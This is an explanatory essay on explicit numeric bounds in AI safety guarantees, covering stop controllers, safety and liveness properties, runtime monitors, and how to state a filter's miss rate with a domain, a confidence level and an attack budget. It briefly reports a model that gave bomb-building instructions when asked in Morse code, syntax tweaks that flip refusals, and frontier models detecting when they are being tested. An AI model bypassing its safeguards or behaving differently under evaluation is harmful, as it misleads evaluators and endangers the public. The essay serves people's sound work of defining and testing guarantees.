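# Checking Explicit Numeric Bounds in AI Safety Guarantees

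## Existence claims and stated bounds

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim, backed by evidence, that the system will or will not behave in a specified way. Developers make such claims about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human supervision. A developer who promises that an agent will stop when told is making an existence claim, meaning that some limit on the wait exists but the developer does not give it. A promise that the agent will stop within three steps of the command is a stated bound, which gives the limit as a number, with a unit (steps) and the conditions under which it holds.

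Suppose a developer promises that an agent will eventually stop after a stop command, and also that it will stop within three steps. If the agent takes a fourth step, the developer has broken the second promise. The first remains unbroken even if the agent is still working an hour or a year later, because it may yet stop.

Either promise depends on a specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu, Durrett and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, records that researchers use "safety" for anything from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". We can refute the first with a speed log, but to check the second we have to decide what counts as bad. "Stop" also needs a precise definition, which must settle whether an agent has stopped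 if it takes no new action but a program it launched earlier keeps sending emails.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means making sure that the specification and the finished system serve the people who depend on them. An agent whose emails keep going out could pass verification but fail validation.

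### A stop controller to check by hand

In a toy example, an agent contains a small program, its stop controller, which is always in one of four states. In Running, the agent works on its task. When a stop command arrives in Running, the controller moves to Finishing-1, where the agent completes its current action. From Finishing-1, the controller moves to Finishing-2 if half-done work needs cleaning up, and otherwise to Halted. From Finishing-2 it moves to Halted, where it stays. Each move is one step, and the controller never stays in a state other than Halted.

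| Steps since the command | States the controller can be in |
|---|---|
| 0 | Running |
| 1 | Finishing-1 |
| 2 | Finishing-2 or Halted |
| 3 | Halted |

The controller must be in Halted after three steps but can still be in Finishing-2 after two, so three steps always suffice and two may not.

Claims like these combine "for all" with "there exists", and the order of the two matters. Call one complete path through the states a run. Here are three claims about the controller, each stronger than the one before:

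- For every run there is a number k such that the run has reached Halted after k steps.
- There is a number k such that every run has reached Halted after k steps.
- Every run has reached Halted after 3 steps.

The toy controller satisfies all three, so it doesn't show how the first differs from the second. The difference appears in a controller that responds to a stop command by first finishing every job in its queue, one per step, where the queue can be any length. With n jobs waiting, it halts after n + 1 steps. Every run halts, but the controller has no uniform bound, meaning a single number of steps within which every run halts. For any proposed number, a long enough queue takes more steps.

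Specification languages have the same gap. Linear temporal logic, a standard notation for behaviour over time, can express "eventually" but cannot limit how long the wait lasts. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) uses Prompt-LTL, an extension with an operator that requires a bounded wait. This corresponds to the second claim in the list, in which a bound must exist but the writer of the specification need not name it.

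The same paper warns that when several processes share a machine, and the scheduler that decides which one runs next can delay one of them without limit, in general no bound on the wait holds. Three steps of the stop controller could therefore take any number of seconds, because the operating system could keep delaying the controller's turn. To promise a bound in seconds, the developer also needs a limit on the time each step takes. If each step takes at most two seconds, including waiting, the agent halts within six seconds.

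### Witnesses, counterexamples and ways of checking

A witness is a concrete object that proves an existence claim when somebody checks it. The run from Running through Finishing-1 and Finishing-2 to Halted is a witness for "some run takes three steps". A counterexample is a single case that refutes a claim about all cases, and the same run is a counterexample to "every run halts within two steps".

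Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies the idea to a gatekeeper who must decide whether a program may run, given that it must never perform some forbidden operation. The number of steps a program takes to perform that operation is enough to prove that it breaks the rule, because the gatekeeper can run the program for that many steps and see whether it does. Finding the number may take very long, but checking it takes a known time.

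Some numbers are harder to check. The number 3 is a witness for the claim that one number covers every run of the toy controller, but checking it requires accounting for every run, not just one. The table above does this by listing every state the controller can reach at each step.

A proof of the same conclusion labels Halted with 0, Finishing-2 with 1, Finishing-1 with 2 and Running with 3. Every permitted move lowers the label by at least one, and no label is below zero, so a run from Running has at most three moves. The queue controller has infinitely many states, so they cannot all be listed, but the same argument shows that it halts within n + 1 steps, using the number of remaining jobs plus one as the label.

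A test gives evidence about the runs it covers. Suppose only one stop in 100 needs the clean-up in Finishing-2. A team that tries 50 stops has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of never seeing it, and may then report in good faith that the agent halts within two steps. Pérez-Acle built a program with this kind of delay. It looks for a whole number whose square is at least one million, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The violation came at step 1,001, so the program would have passed a test of 1,000 steps.

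People settle for tests mostly because a system can have too many states to check them all. The toy controller has four states, but a machine with m bits of memory has 2 to the power m. With 64 bits, the space an ordinary computer uses to store one large number, a machine has about 18 billion billion states, and checking them at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Logical solvers can often avoid checking states one by one, but not always.

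Alur and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Formal verification, which covers both proofs and exhaustive checks by machine, gives real guarantees, but it scales badly and requires assumptions about the system's environment. Statistical methods handle complex systems better but can miss rare events. Testing gives no formal guarantee. They also count counterexamples as valuable results, which seems right, because a developer whose attempted proof ends in a specific bad run at least knows what to fix.

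### Limits on steps, queries, errors and resources

Limits can apply to more than time. The table pairs an existence claim with a stated bound for four kinds of limit, using invented numbers.

| Limit on | Existence claim | Stated bound | What would refute the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | The agent stops at some point after a stop command | The agent halts within 3 steps of a stop command | One log in which it has not halted after the third step |
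| Queries | Some number of queries is too few to break the safeguard | No attacker of a described kind gets a forbidden answer within 1,000 queries | One transcript in which such an attacker succeeds by query 1,000 |
| Error rate | The filter's miss rate has some upper limit | The filter misses at most 1 in 1,000 harmful requests from a described source | More misses in a random sample than that rate can plausibly produce |
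| Resource use | Each task uses a finite amount of computing | No task uses more than 10 hours on one processor | One meter reading above 10 hours |

Three of the existence claims are true of practically anything, so a reader learns nothing from them. Every safeguard survives zero queries, every miss rate is at most 100%, and every task that ends has used a finite amount of computing. The claim about steps does rule out an agent that runs forever. Someone who can read the controller's code may find an endless loop that disproves the claim, but nobody can disprove it from logs or by watching the agent.

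The stated bounds differ in what it takes to refute them. One bad case is enough to refute a bound on steps, queries or resources. (The query bound is a minimum on the attacker's effort, while the others are maximums, but one successful attack using fewer queries still refutes it.) For an error rate, one bad case is only weak evidence against the bound. If the filter's true miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 harmful requests will contain at least one miss about 63% of the time. Only about one such sample in nine million would contain ten or more misses, so a reviewer who found ten could reject the bound with confidence.

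A developer can enforce a resource limit without being able to predict what a task will need. Pérez-Acle gives the example of Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs for its users and caps the computation of every transaction with a budget of "gas". Such a cap holds because the machine imposes it, but it doesn't guarantee that the task will be finished, or in a tidy state, when the budget runs out.

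### Who needs the number

European law already contains a requirement of the "will stop" kind. In the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". The article sets no limit on the time or number of steps this may take. A system that halts in a second and one that takes forty minutes could both satisfy the wording, and a regulator who thinks forty minutes is too long would have to argue from the article's general aims.

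There is a decent reason to leave a number out of the Act, which covers very different systems and asks in Article 14 for oversight in proportion to risk, autonomy and context. A single number for a system that sorts job applications and one that controls a power grid would be wrong for at least one of them. But each system still needs a number, which should go in a technical standard or the provider's own documentation. There is still some time to write it, since the rules will bind the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

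A reviewer needs to know what evidence would count against a claim. If the claim is "halts within three steps", the reviewer can ask for the logs and the controller's code and knows what to look for in them. If the claim is only "will stop", it gives no bound to check, and the reviewer and developer tend to end up discussing how confident the developer feels.

A stated bound lets the developer build other safeguards around it. If the agent halts within three steps, a separate watchdog program can cut its network access at step four without ever interrupting a proper shutdown. If the guarantee is only that the agent halts "eventually", there is no step at which the developer can safely set the watchdog. Checking the bound also catches later design changes that break it. For example, if an engineer adds a state Finishing-3, the three-step check fails and somebody notices. However, stating a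 bound is a risk for the developer, because it can be publicly shown to be false, while an existence claim hardly ever can. This probably explains some of the appeal of vague wording.

### How far frontier models are from such guarantees

Nobody can yet give strong quantitative guarantees about the behaviour of the most capable AI models. The *Singapore Consensus* sets out the goal of quantitative bounds on risk, comparable to those that industry standards require for jet engines and nuclear reactors. It describes formal verification as the special case that gives a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but concedes that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. In mid-2026, these methods were still neither common nor practical for frontier systems.

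Measurement is part of the difficulty. Tegmark and colleagues find that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. A benchmark may measure test-taking skill, its results may not carry over to real use, and it may miss an abstract quality such as deceptiveness. A bound based on such a measurement has the same faults, even if it is stated to many decimal places.

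Current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a model that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. A test suite in plain English could have found no failures, and that result would have been accurate for plain English. The worst behaviour that evaluators find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that the model can do. Frontier models can now often detect that they are being tested, which makes harmful behaviour even harder to rule out.

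The prospects are better for the ordinary software around a model. Tegmark and colleagues say formal verification could cover AI-written code, scaffolding (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and containment measures. A stop controller belongs in that group. Its three-step bound can hold whatever the model does, provided that the model cannot rewrite the controller or take the processor time it needs. The developer also has to show that this condition is met.

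## Telling which claims can be checked

How a safety claim combines "for all" with "there exists" determines what evidence could settle it. Let F(x, k) be a statement, checkable in a known time, about one case x and one number k. For the stop controller, x is a run and F(x, k) means run x has reached Halted after k steps. For a company that promises to repair security flaws in its AI system, x is a reported flaw and F(x, k) means the company repaired flaw x within k days. Both examples have too many possible cases to check one by one.

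| Form of the claim | Example | What a finite set of observations can do |
|---|---|---|
| For all x, F(x, 30) | The company repairs every flaw within 30 days | Refute the claim, with one counterexample |
| There is an x with F(x, 30) | The company repairs at least one flaw within 30 days | Confirm the claim, with one witness |
| There is a k such that, for all x, F(x, k) | The company has some time limit that it always meets | Neither |
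| For every x there is a k with F(x, k) | The company repairs every flaw in the end | Neither |

One flaw still open after day 30 refutes the promise to fix every flaw within 30 days. On-time repairs can't prove the promise, however many there are, because the next one may be late. The reverse is true of claims that something exists. For example, a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, might claim that some prompt makes a model explain how to build a bomb. Finding one such prompt would prove the claim, but a year of failed attempts would not disprove it.

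Suppose that a flaw has been open for 400 days. This refutes every promised limit of 400 days or less, but not the claim that some limit exists, because the company can reply that its limit is 500. A critic would need a counterexample to every possible limit to refute that claim by observation, and the company would have to check every future flaw to confirm it. Observation also can't refute the claim that the company repairs every flaw eventually, since the company may repair the open flaw tomorrow.

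Proof can still establish claims of all four forms, as the labels on the queue controller did for "every run halts".

The last two claims in the table are equivalent if the number of cases is finite and F(x, k) stays true as k grows, because the largest of the individual numbers then covers every case. This helps little if nobody can find that number. The table also assumes that a single case is easy to judge, but if nobody has defined "repaired", people can argue about one flaw for as long as they would about all of them.

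### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists sort claims about running systems in a similar way. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. "Safety" is a technical term here that applies regardless of how much harm is at stake, so "the agent never prints the letter e" is a safety property.

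Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops simply repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. Their definitions come down to this:

- In a safety property, every execution that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right.
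- In a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property.

"The agent eventually halts" is a liveness property, because any log of a running agent could still be extended to reach the Halted state.

"The agent halts within three steps of the command" is a safety property, because a run that has not halted after the third step has violated it, whatever happens later. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi show in *From Liveness to Promptness* that "within three steps" is just shorthand for "now, or one step from now, or two, or three". "Eventually" cannot be written out as a finite list in this way.

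Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that a promise to respond within a certain time has many characteristics of safety, and attributes this to the fact that time keeps moving. That condition matters for limits counted in steps. If the operating system never gives the stop controller its third turn, the agent hangs without breaking the three-step promise, but it does break a six-second limit.

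Many real requirements combine safety and liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a reviewer can always separate the part that logs can refute from the part that they can't. For example, the AI Act requires that a system can come to a halt in a safe state. "It never halts in an unsafe state" is a safety property, and a log of an agent that halted halfway through a bank transfer could refute it. No log could refute the other part, "it halts", because it is a liveness property.

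The two parts also need different proofs. The usual way to prove safety is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one usually finds a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the labels 3, 2, 1 and 0 on the stop controller.

### What a monitor can report

A monitor is a program that reads a system's log as it grows and reports whether the system has satisfied or violated a property. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes the standard design, which has three verdicts. The monitor reports "true" if every possible continuation of the log satisfies the property, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise. The paper's monitor for the property that a certain event eventually occurs reports "unknown" until the event occurs and "true" from then on, so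 it never reports "false".

A log can therefore confirm that an agent halts, but cannot refute it. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call a property a guarantee property if, whenever it is true, some finite log confirms it. When stop commands can keep coming, no finite log can confirm or refute "the agent eventually obeys every stop command". The agent could ignore a later command however many it has obeyed, and it could still obey any that it has ignored so far. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, discuss the same property for a program that grants requests to use a shared resource. The verdict remains "unknown" after every finite log, and they call monitoring the property "futile".

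A deadline changes this. If the property requires the system to answer every request within 745 milliseconds, one late answer produces the verdict "false". Grosen and colleagues also mention the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose control program had to wait eight seconds before switching between X-ray and electron modes. They suggest a monitor for this rule might have saved lives.

A developer may tell a reviewer that a property is "monitorable" even if a monitor could never detect a violation of it. Grosen and colleagues count a property as strongly monitorable if a conclusive verdict remains possible after every log. "The agent eventually halts" qualifies because the agent could always still halt, and the monitor would then return "true". But if the agent hangs, the monitor returns "unknown" no matter how long it runs. The reviewer should ask which verdicts the monitor can return,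 and especially whether it can ever return "false".

For some properties, whether a monitor can still reach a verdict depends on the log so far. Ferrando and Cardoso propose monitors that detect when a verdict is no longer possible and stop running. In one of their examples, a rover inspecting a nuclear facility, this frees scarce memory and processor time. Operators also learn that the property is no longer monitored, which seems at least as valuable.

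*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) extends the classification from yes-or-no properties to quantities such as response time. A finite log can refute a false claim that the maximum response time is at most v, because some wait exceeds v. Likewise, a single response faster than v refutes the claim that the minimum is at least v.

Boker and colleagues show, however, that no finite log can refute a claim that a long-run average is at most v, or that it is at least v. Suppose a developer claims that an agent takes three steps to halt on average, and the first 1,000 stops take 60 steps each. Another 57,000 stops of two steps each would bring the average down to exactly three. The developer can make the claim refutable by limiting the average to three steps over any 1,000 consecutive stops. The first 1,000 stops would then refute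 it.

### A loop that always ends but has no bound

A small change to the toy stop controller removes its uniform bound. Suppose the clean-up in Finishing-2 can find another unfinished action, in which case the controller returns to Finishing-1. Assume also that it never repeats this loop forever.

We now assume that every run halts. A run that returns to Finishing-1 n times takes 2n + 2 steps if it halts from Finishing-1, or 2n + 3 if it halts from Finishing-2. A run with no returns takes two or three steps, as in the original controller. A run with 50 returns takes 102 or 103, so 100 steps is not a bound. No other number is a bound either, because a run can return enough times to exceed it.

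The old proof also fails. Finishing-2 had the label 1 and Finishing-1 had the label 2, so the new move raises the label from 1 to 2. No other fixed labels would work, because every move must lower the label, but a run that goes around the loop returns to the same state and therefore the same label.

Alur and Henzinger handle a similar problem in *Finitary Fairness* by adding a variable that starts at some unspecified whole number. Here the variable is r, the number of returns still to come. We label Halted with 0, Finishing-2 with 2r + 1, Finishing-1 with 2r + 2 and Running with 2r + 3. If r is 4 in Finishing-2, the label is 9, and a return to Finishing-1 reduces r to 3 and the label to 8. Every move lowers the label, which proves that a run takes at most 2r + 3 steps, but nobody has yet supplied a value for r.

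A system with only four states can lack a bound because of the assumption about the loop. Kupferman and colleagues explain why a system that needs no such assumption has a bound on the wait for a single event. A wait longer than the number of states passes through some state twice. The system could then repeat that stretch forever, and the event might never come. So if the event always comes, it comes within as many steps as there are states. (Checkers can use such a number as a completeness threshold, which the section on step limits explains.) The assumption rules out going around the loop forever but still allows any finite number of repeats, so the wait can be arbitrarily long.

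Compound claims can lack a bound even without an assumption. In an example from the same paper, a system starts in a state where some condition q holds and may stay there for any length of time. If it leaves, q is false for one step and then true forever. If q means "no network traffic", every run eventually goes quiet for good, but there is no limit on how late the single burst of traffic can come. Kupferman and colleagues find this troubling because designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some bound", which would be wrong here.

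They introduced prompt temporal logic, the notation mentioned earlier that requires a bounded wait, to close this gap. A checking algorithm for it has to cover every k at once, so it searches for a run that passes through a cycle while it waits. Repeating the cycle enough times gives a counterexample to any k. The cycle between Finishing-1 and Finishing-2 in the modified stop controller is an example. The search time grows linearly with the size of the system and exponentially with the length of the specification. The problem is in the same complexity class as checking ordinary "eventually".

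Even so, a prompt system may be very slow. Kupferman and colleagues give a family of short specifications that require a counter with n binary digits to count up to its maximum, which takes 2^n − 1 steps, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 digits. The system satisfies the prompt specification because a bound exists, but a developer who needs a shutdown this week also has to ask what the bound is.

To get a number for the modified controller, the developer must limit the returns. Alur and Henzinger argue that "never postponed forever" is usually a weaker assumption than necessary. A real scheduler that makes no random choices has finitely many states, so if it can't postpone a waiting process forever, there is a limit to how long it can postpone it. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* includes such a limit in its claim: for every limit b on the scheduler's delays,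 there is a k that covers all runs. In the toy controller, b is the largest permitted number of returns and k is 2b + 3. The developer can enforce b with a counter that forces the controller into Halted after, for example, ten returns. The agent then halts within 23 steps, though it may leave some work half-done.

Alur and Henzinger note that their argument does not cover schedulers that make random choices. Suppose the controller flips a fair coin whenever it reaches Finishing-2 and goes back on heads. There is still no uniform bound, but the chance of 20 or more returns is below one in a million, so the agent halts within 41 steps with probability above 99.9999%.

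If the agent restarts after each stop, a single run can lack a bound too. The agent might make one return after the first command, two after the second, and one more each time after that. It obeys every command, but the waits have no upper bound. *Finitary winning in omega-regular games* confirms that the difference between "eventually" and "within some fixed bound" arises for repeated goals of this kind and disappears for goals that a system has to reach only once. Within one run, a single wait that ends is bounded by its own length. Boker and colleagues point out that the average response time can be infinite even when every request gets a response, as happens here because the waits keep growing.

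### Bounds that exist but do not help

Sometimes we can prove that a uniform bound exists and still have no way to find it. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a finite list of internal states and a tape for reading and writing symbols. There are only finitely many machines with n states and two symbols, so among those that halt when started on a blank tape, one runs longest. Mathematicians call its number of steps the Busy Beaver number for n. The numbers for one to five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. A group of mostly amateur researchers proved the last value in 2024.

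No algorithm can compute the Busy Beaver number, or even an upper bound on it, for every number of states. An algorithm that did so could also decide whether any given machine halts, because a machine still running after that many steps will never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all machines. A special proof may still establish a particular Busy Beaver number, as one did for five states.

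If an agent writes and runs its own programs of up to 10,000 characters, there are finitely many programs it can write, so there is some number of steps k within which every program that halts will have halted. This claim has the strong form "there is a k for all x", and it is true of every such agent, whatever its design. However, an operator can't use it to decide when to give up on a program, because it gives no value for k. A budget that cuts programs off after a stated number of steps does give the operator a usable limit.

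Monitoring has a similar limit. Grosen and colleagues study specifications written as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. For a class of deterministic automata, an algorithm can compute how many events and how much time must pass before a monitor can reach a verdict. For a broader class that allows several possible moves at the same point, they prove that no algorithm can compute these bounds.

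In other cases a bound is easy to prove but gives the reader almost no information. Suppose a classifier flags an image as harmful when its score is above zero, and the score changes smoothly with the image. Any small enough change to a flagged image then leaves it flagged. The developer can therefore truthfully say that the decision is stable within "some positive radius" of every image that is not exactly on the boundary. But if pixels take whole-number brightness values from 0 to 255, the smallest possible change to an image is 1, so a radius of 0.3 contains only the original image. And if inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, no single positive radius works for all of them. A certified radius, which a later section covers, has to be a specific number.

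Amjad and colleagues prove that this situation and the one with logs have the same mathematical structure. They define the distance between two different runs as 2 to the power −m, where m is the number of states before the runs first differ. A property is then a guarantee property exactly when, for every run that satisfies it, all runs within some positive distance also satisfy it.

One run goes from Running through Finishing-1 and Finishing-2 to Halted. Any run at a distance of less than 1/8 from it shares those four states, so it also halts. A run of the modified controller that halts after 103 steps needs a radius of 2 to the power −103. Claiming "some positive radius" is therefore equivalent to claiming that the run halts "after some number of steps", and neither claim gives the number.

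### What existence proofs are good for

A proof that a number exists can be useful before anyone knows the number, because it shows that a search for it will end. If a proof shows that some k makes F(x, k) true for a given x, a program can find such a k by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. Without the proof, someone who has searched for a week cannot tell whether the search is slow or will never succeed. This method does not find a uniform bound, because checking even one candidate would mean going through every x.

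Some existence proofs also contain an unstated numeric bound. One example is Euclid's proof that there is a prime number above any whole number n. The proof uses the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, plus 1. This number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any whole number from 2 to n, so its prime factors are all larger than n. The next prime after n is therefore at most the product plus 1, which is an explicit bound but a very loose one. For n = 10, the bound is 3,628,801 and the next prime is 11.

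The logician Ulrich Kohlenbach and colleagues have developed this kind of extraction into a field called proof mining, building on questions that Georg Kreisel raised in the 1950s. Their theorems cover large classes of proofs that "for every x there is a k with F(x, k)", including proofs by contradiction, and guarantee that one can extract a computable bound on k from each. Under suitable conditions, the same bound holds for a range of x. Kohlenbach and colleagues have used the method to find explicit rates for procedures that approach a solution step by step.

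Convergence claims are harder to check. Consider a sequence that never decreases and stays between 0 and 1, such as the best benchmark score that a training run has reached by each checkpoint. By a standard theorem the sequence converges, so for any tolerance there is a checkpoint after which the score never rises by more than that tolerance in total. Limit theorems about AI systems often have this form (see the section on world models). The claim covers all later checkpoints, so nobody can confirm that a given checkpoint qualifies by looking at finitely many scores. In 1949 Ernst Specker constructed a computable sequence of this kind for which no algorithm can take an arbitrary tolerance and compute when the sequence settles to within it.

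The mathematician Terence Tao's finite convergence principle replaces this with a weaker claim that includes an explicit number. For example, it guarantees that the first 1,001 checkpoints contain a stretch of 100 steps over which the score rises by no more than 0.1. The steps from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 1,001 divide into ten stretches of 100. If the score rose by more than 0.1 in every stretch, it would rise by more than 1 in total, which is impossible. The bound of 1,001 therefore holds for every sequence of this kind.

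Tao's principle also allows the required length to depend on where the stretch begins. If the stretch must run from some checkpoint N to checkpoint 2N, the ten stretches run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and so on, and the bound becomes 1,024. Neither version shows that the score has stopped rising. A developer is guaranteed a quiet stretch of 100 checkpoints by checkpoint 1,001, but the score may still jump at the first checkpoint after that stretch.

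## Rewriting a safety claim with its numbers

A chatbot company might say "our filter reliably blocks dangerous requests". The filter is a program that reads each request and decides whether to pass it to the model. No evidence could refute the claim, because the company has not defined "reliably" or "dangerous". To turn the claim into a stated bound, the company must supply eight things, in this order: the quantity and its unit, the operational domain, the number, the confidence level, the attack budget, the assumptions, the evidence an outsider would need, and the decision rule. The filter's figures in this section are illustrative.

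### The eight items

The company first decides what to count. It can define a miss as a dangerous request that the filter lets through, and measure misses per dangerous request. Leaving out the unit can make a useless filter look good. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a filter that blocks nothing lets a dangerous request through in only 0.01% of all requests. The company also needs to define "dangerous", for example with a written guide to which requests count as asking for help with a chemical or biological weapon. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's.

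The operational domain is the set of inputs and conditions that the bound covers. Here it is English text requests of up to 2,000 words, and outside specialists write 50,000 dangerous requests to represent that domain. Without a stated domain, a customer may assume that the bound also covers images, Spanish or Morse code. Even small changes of format can matter. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems by statistical tests, cites research in which minor changes of syntax made leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5–20%.

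The number is a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Without it, the company has claimed only that the filter has some miss rate. Since the evidence comes from a random sample, and a lucky sample can make a bad filter look good, the company also states a confidence level, which is how often its procedure gives a correct bound over repeated use. If it left this out, "1 in 1,000" could simply mean one miss in a test of 1,000 requests. At 95% confidence, that test supports no limit lower than about 4.7 in 1,000. One miss in 5,000 requests supports a limit of 0.95 in 1,000, which is just good enough. (The section on failure rates explains how to calculate such limits.)

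A random sample of requests does not represent an attacker who keeps rewording a refused request until it gets through. If the company doesn't state the attack budget, meaning the queries, time, money or compute it assumes an attacker has, readers may take a result about ordinary requests as a promise about determined attackers. Even someone who just sends 50 different dangerous requests has about a 5% chance of getting at least one past a filter with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and a skilled attacker can also learn from each refusal. The company therefore adds a second bound: at most one attacker in ten succeeds within 50 queries, after which the system suspends the account. If 30 hired attackers all fail, that supports the bound at 95% confidence.

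Each assumption needs a check, because a false one can invalidate the result without anyone noticing. Suppose about 1 in 200 requests in the specialists' collection is harmless and was included by mistake, and the filter rightly lets these through. A test of 5,000 requests will then wrongly count about 25 as misses. Two reviewers can check for such mistakes by labeling every request independently and seeing how often they disagree. The company also assumes that real dangerous requests resemble the specialists' ones, that its engineers have not trained the filter on them, and that the filter has not changed since the test. If the company builds on another firm's model, the last assumption can fail without the company knowing, because the supplier may update the model without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out.

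Levy and Perl's method, RoMA, pairs an assumption with a check. The tester makes small random changes to an input, records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer after each change, and assumes that these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The tester then checks this assumption with a standard statistical test. If the scores fail the test even after a mathematical transformation, the tester has to narrow the domain or count every case. In one experiment where the scores failed, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but Levy and Perl hold that such a result cannot support a formal certificate.

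To repeat the test, an outsider needs the labelling guide, the sampling procedure, the filter's decision on every sampled request, and access to the exact version that the company tested. Publishing the sampled requests would help attackers, so an auditor should hold them instead.

The decision rule sets, before the test, how an uncertain or borderline result will be treated. Suppose the filter misses two of 5,000 requests. The company could claim success based on the observed rate of 0.4 in 1,000, while a critic could point to the 95% upper limit of about 1.3 in 1,000. Under Levy and Perl's rule, the system passes only if the upper limit is no higher than the permitted rate, which for this filter means at most one miss. This is so strict that a filter with a tenth of the permitted miss rate would still fail about 9% of the time. The rule must also restrict retests, because a filter that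 misses exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 4% chance of passing a single test but about a 56% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

The complete claim might read:

> Version 3.2 of our filter lets through at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous English text requests of up to 2,000 words (95% confidence). Our published guide defines which requests count as dangerous. At most 1 in 10 attackers with ordinary user access gets a dangerous request past the filter within 50 queries (95% confidence). We assume that our test requests resemble real ones, that reviewers label them correctly and that nobody has trained the filter on them, and we publish our checks of these assumptions every quarter. An outside auditor holds the requests, labels and results and can repeat both tests. If the filter misses more than one of 5,000 randomly chosen requests, or any of 30 hired attackers succeeds, we withdraw the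 claim until a changed version passes with new requests and new attackers. We report every test, and the claim lapses whenever we change the filter.

### Choosing the number

The limit should come from the harm that people can tolerate. Suppose the company expects 10,000 dangerous requests a year, and the model refuses nine in ten of those that get past the filter. The company and its regulator decide they can tolerate one harmful answer a year on average. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 lets ten requests through, the model refuses nine of them, and one harmful answer remains. The model's refusal rate is another assumption to add to the list, because wording that gets past the filter may also get past the model. In the worst case, the model gives harmful answers to all ten requests, and the limit would have to be 1 in 10,000.

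A limit chosen after the test to fit the result can't fail that test, and it doesn't show whether three harmful answers a year are acceptable. For example, if the filter missed eight of 5,000 requests, the company could then truthfully claim a miss rate of at most 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

Levy and Perl want a public authority to fix both the acceptable failure rate and the domain before anyone tests the system. They compare the choice to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They acknowledge that a badly chosen domain would produce a certificate of compliance "against a flawed metric".

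A tolerable limit may also be too low to verify by testing. Levy and Perl apply the aviation limit to the camera system of an automatic brake, and suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, to calculate the sample size needed for 99% confidence. For a limit of one in a billion, the formula gives about 2.3 billion billion samples. Other methods need far fewer, though still billions. A developer in this position should keep the limit and admit that the evidence doesn't show the system meets it, or add a second safeguard so that the first can have a looser limit.

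### Averages and uniform bounds

The filter's miss rate is an average over the specialists' collection. Suppose the collection covers ten kinds of weapon equally, and the filter misses no requests about nine of them and 1 in 100 about the tenth. The average miss rate is then 1 in 1,000, although the rate for the tenth kind is ten times higher.

A uniform bound would limit the miss rate to 1 in 1,000 for every kind of weapon. It would require more testing, since each kind needs its own sample of several thousand requests. Each test can stay at 95% confidence because the filter has to pass all ten, and a filter that exceeds the limit for some kind of weapon has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that kind. The bound would still be an average within each kind.

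An average is the right measure if the company cares about the total number of harmful answers and users' requests stay roughly the same. If people can choose what to ask, as attackers do, the weakest category matters more. Levy and Perl's procedure for whole systems usually averages its scores over many sample inputs, so a system could pass it and still fail often on inputs near a few of those samples.

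### Vacuous bounds

A claim can have all eight items and still rule out no possible result. "The filter misses at most 100% of dangerous requests" is an obviously vacuous bound. Vacuous bounds are harder to spot when they come out of a long formula, as they did for years in neural network theory.

That theory tries to limit how often a trained model will err on new data. The error on the training examples is too optimistic, because training fitted the model to them. A generalisation bound adds a penalty for this. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, start from a simple version:

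true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Here C is the size of the compressed model in bits, m is the number of independent training examples, and the bound holds with confidence 1 − δ. There are about 2^C models of C bits. The more models there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one fits the examples by luck, so the penalty grows with C and shrinks as m grows.

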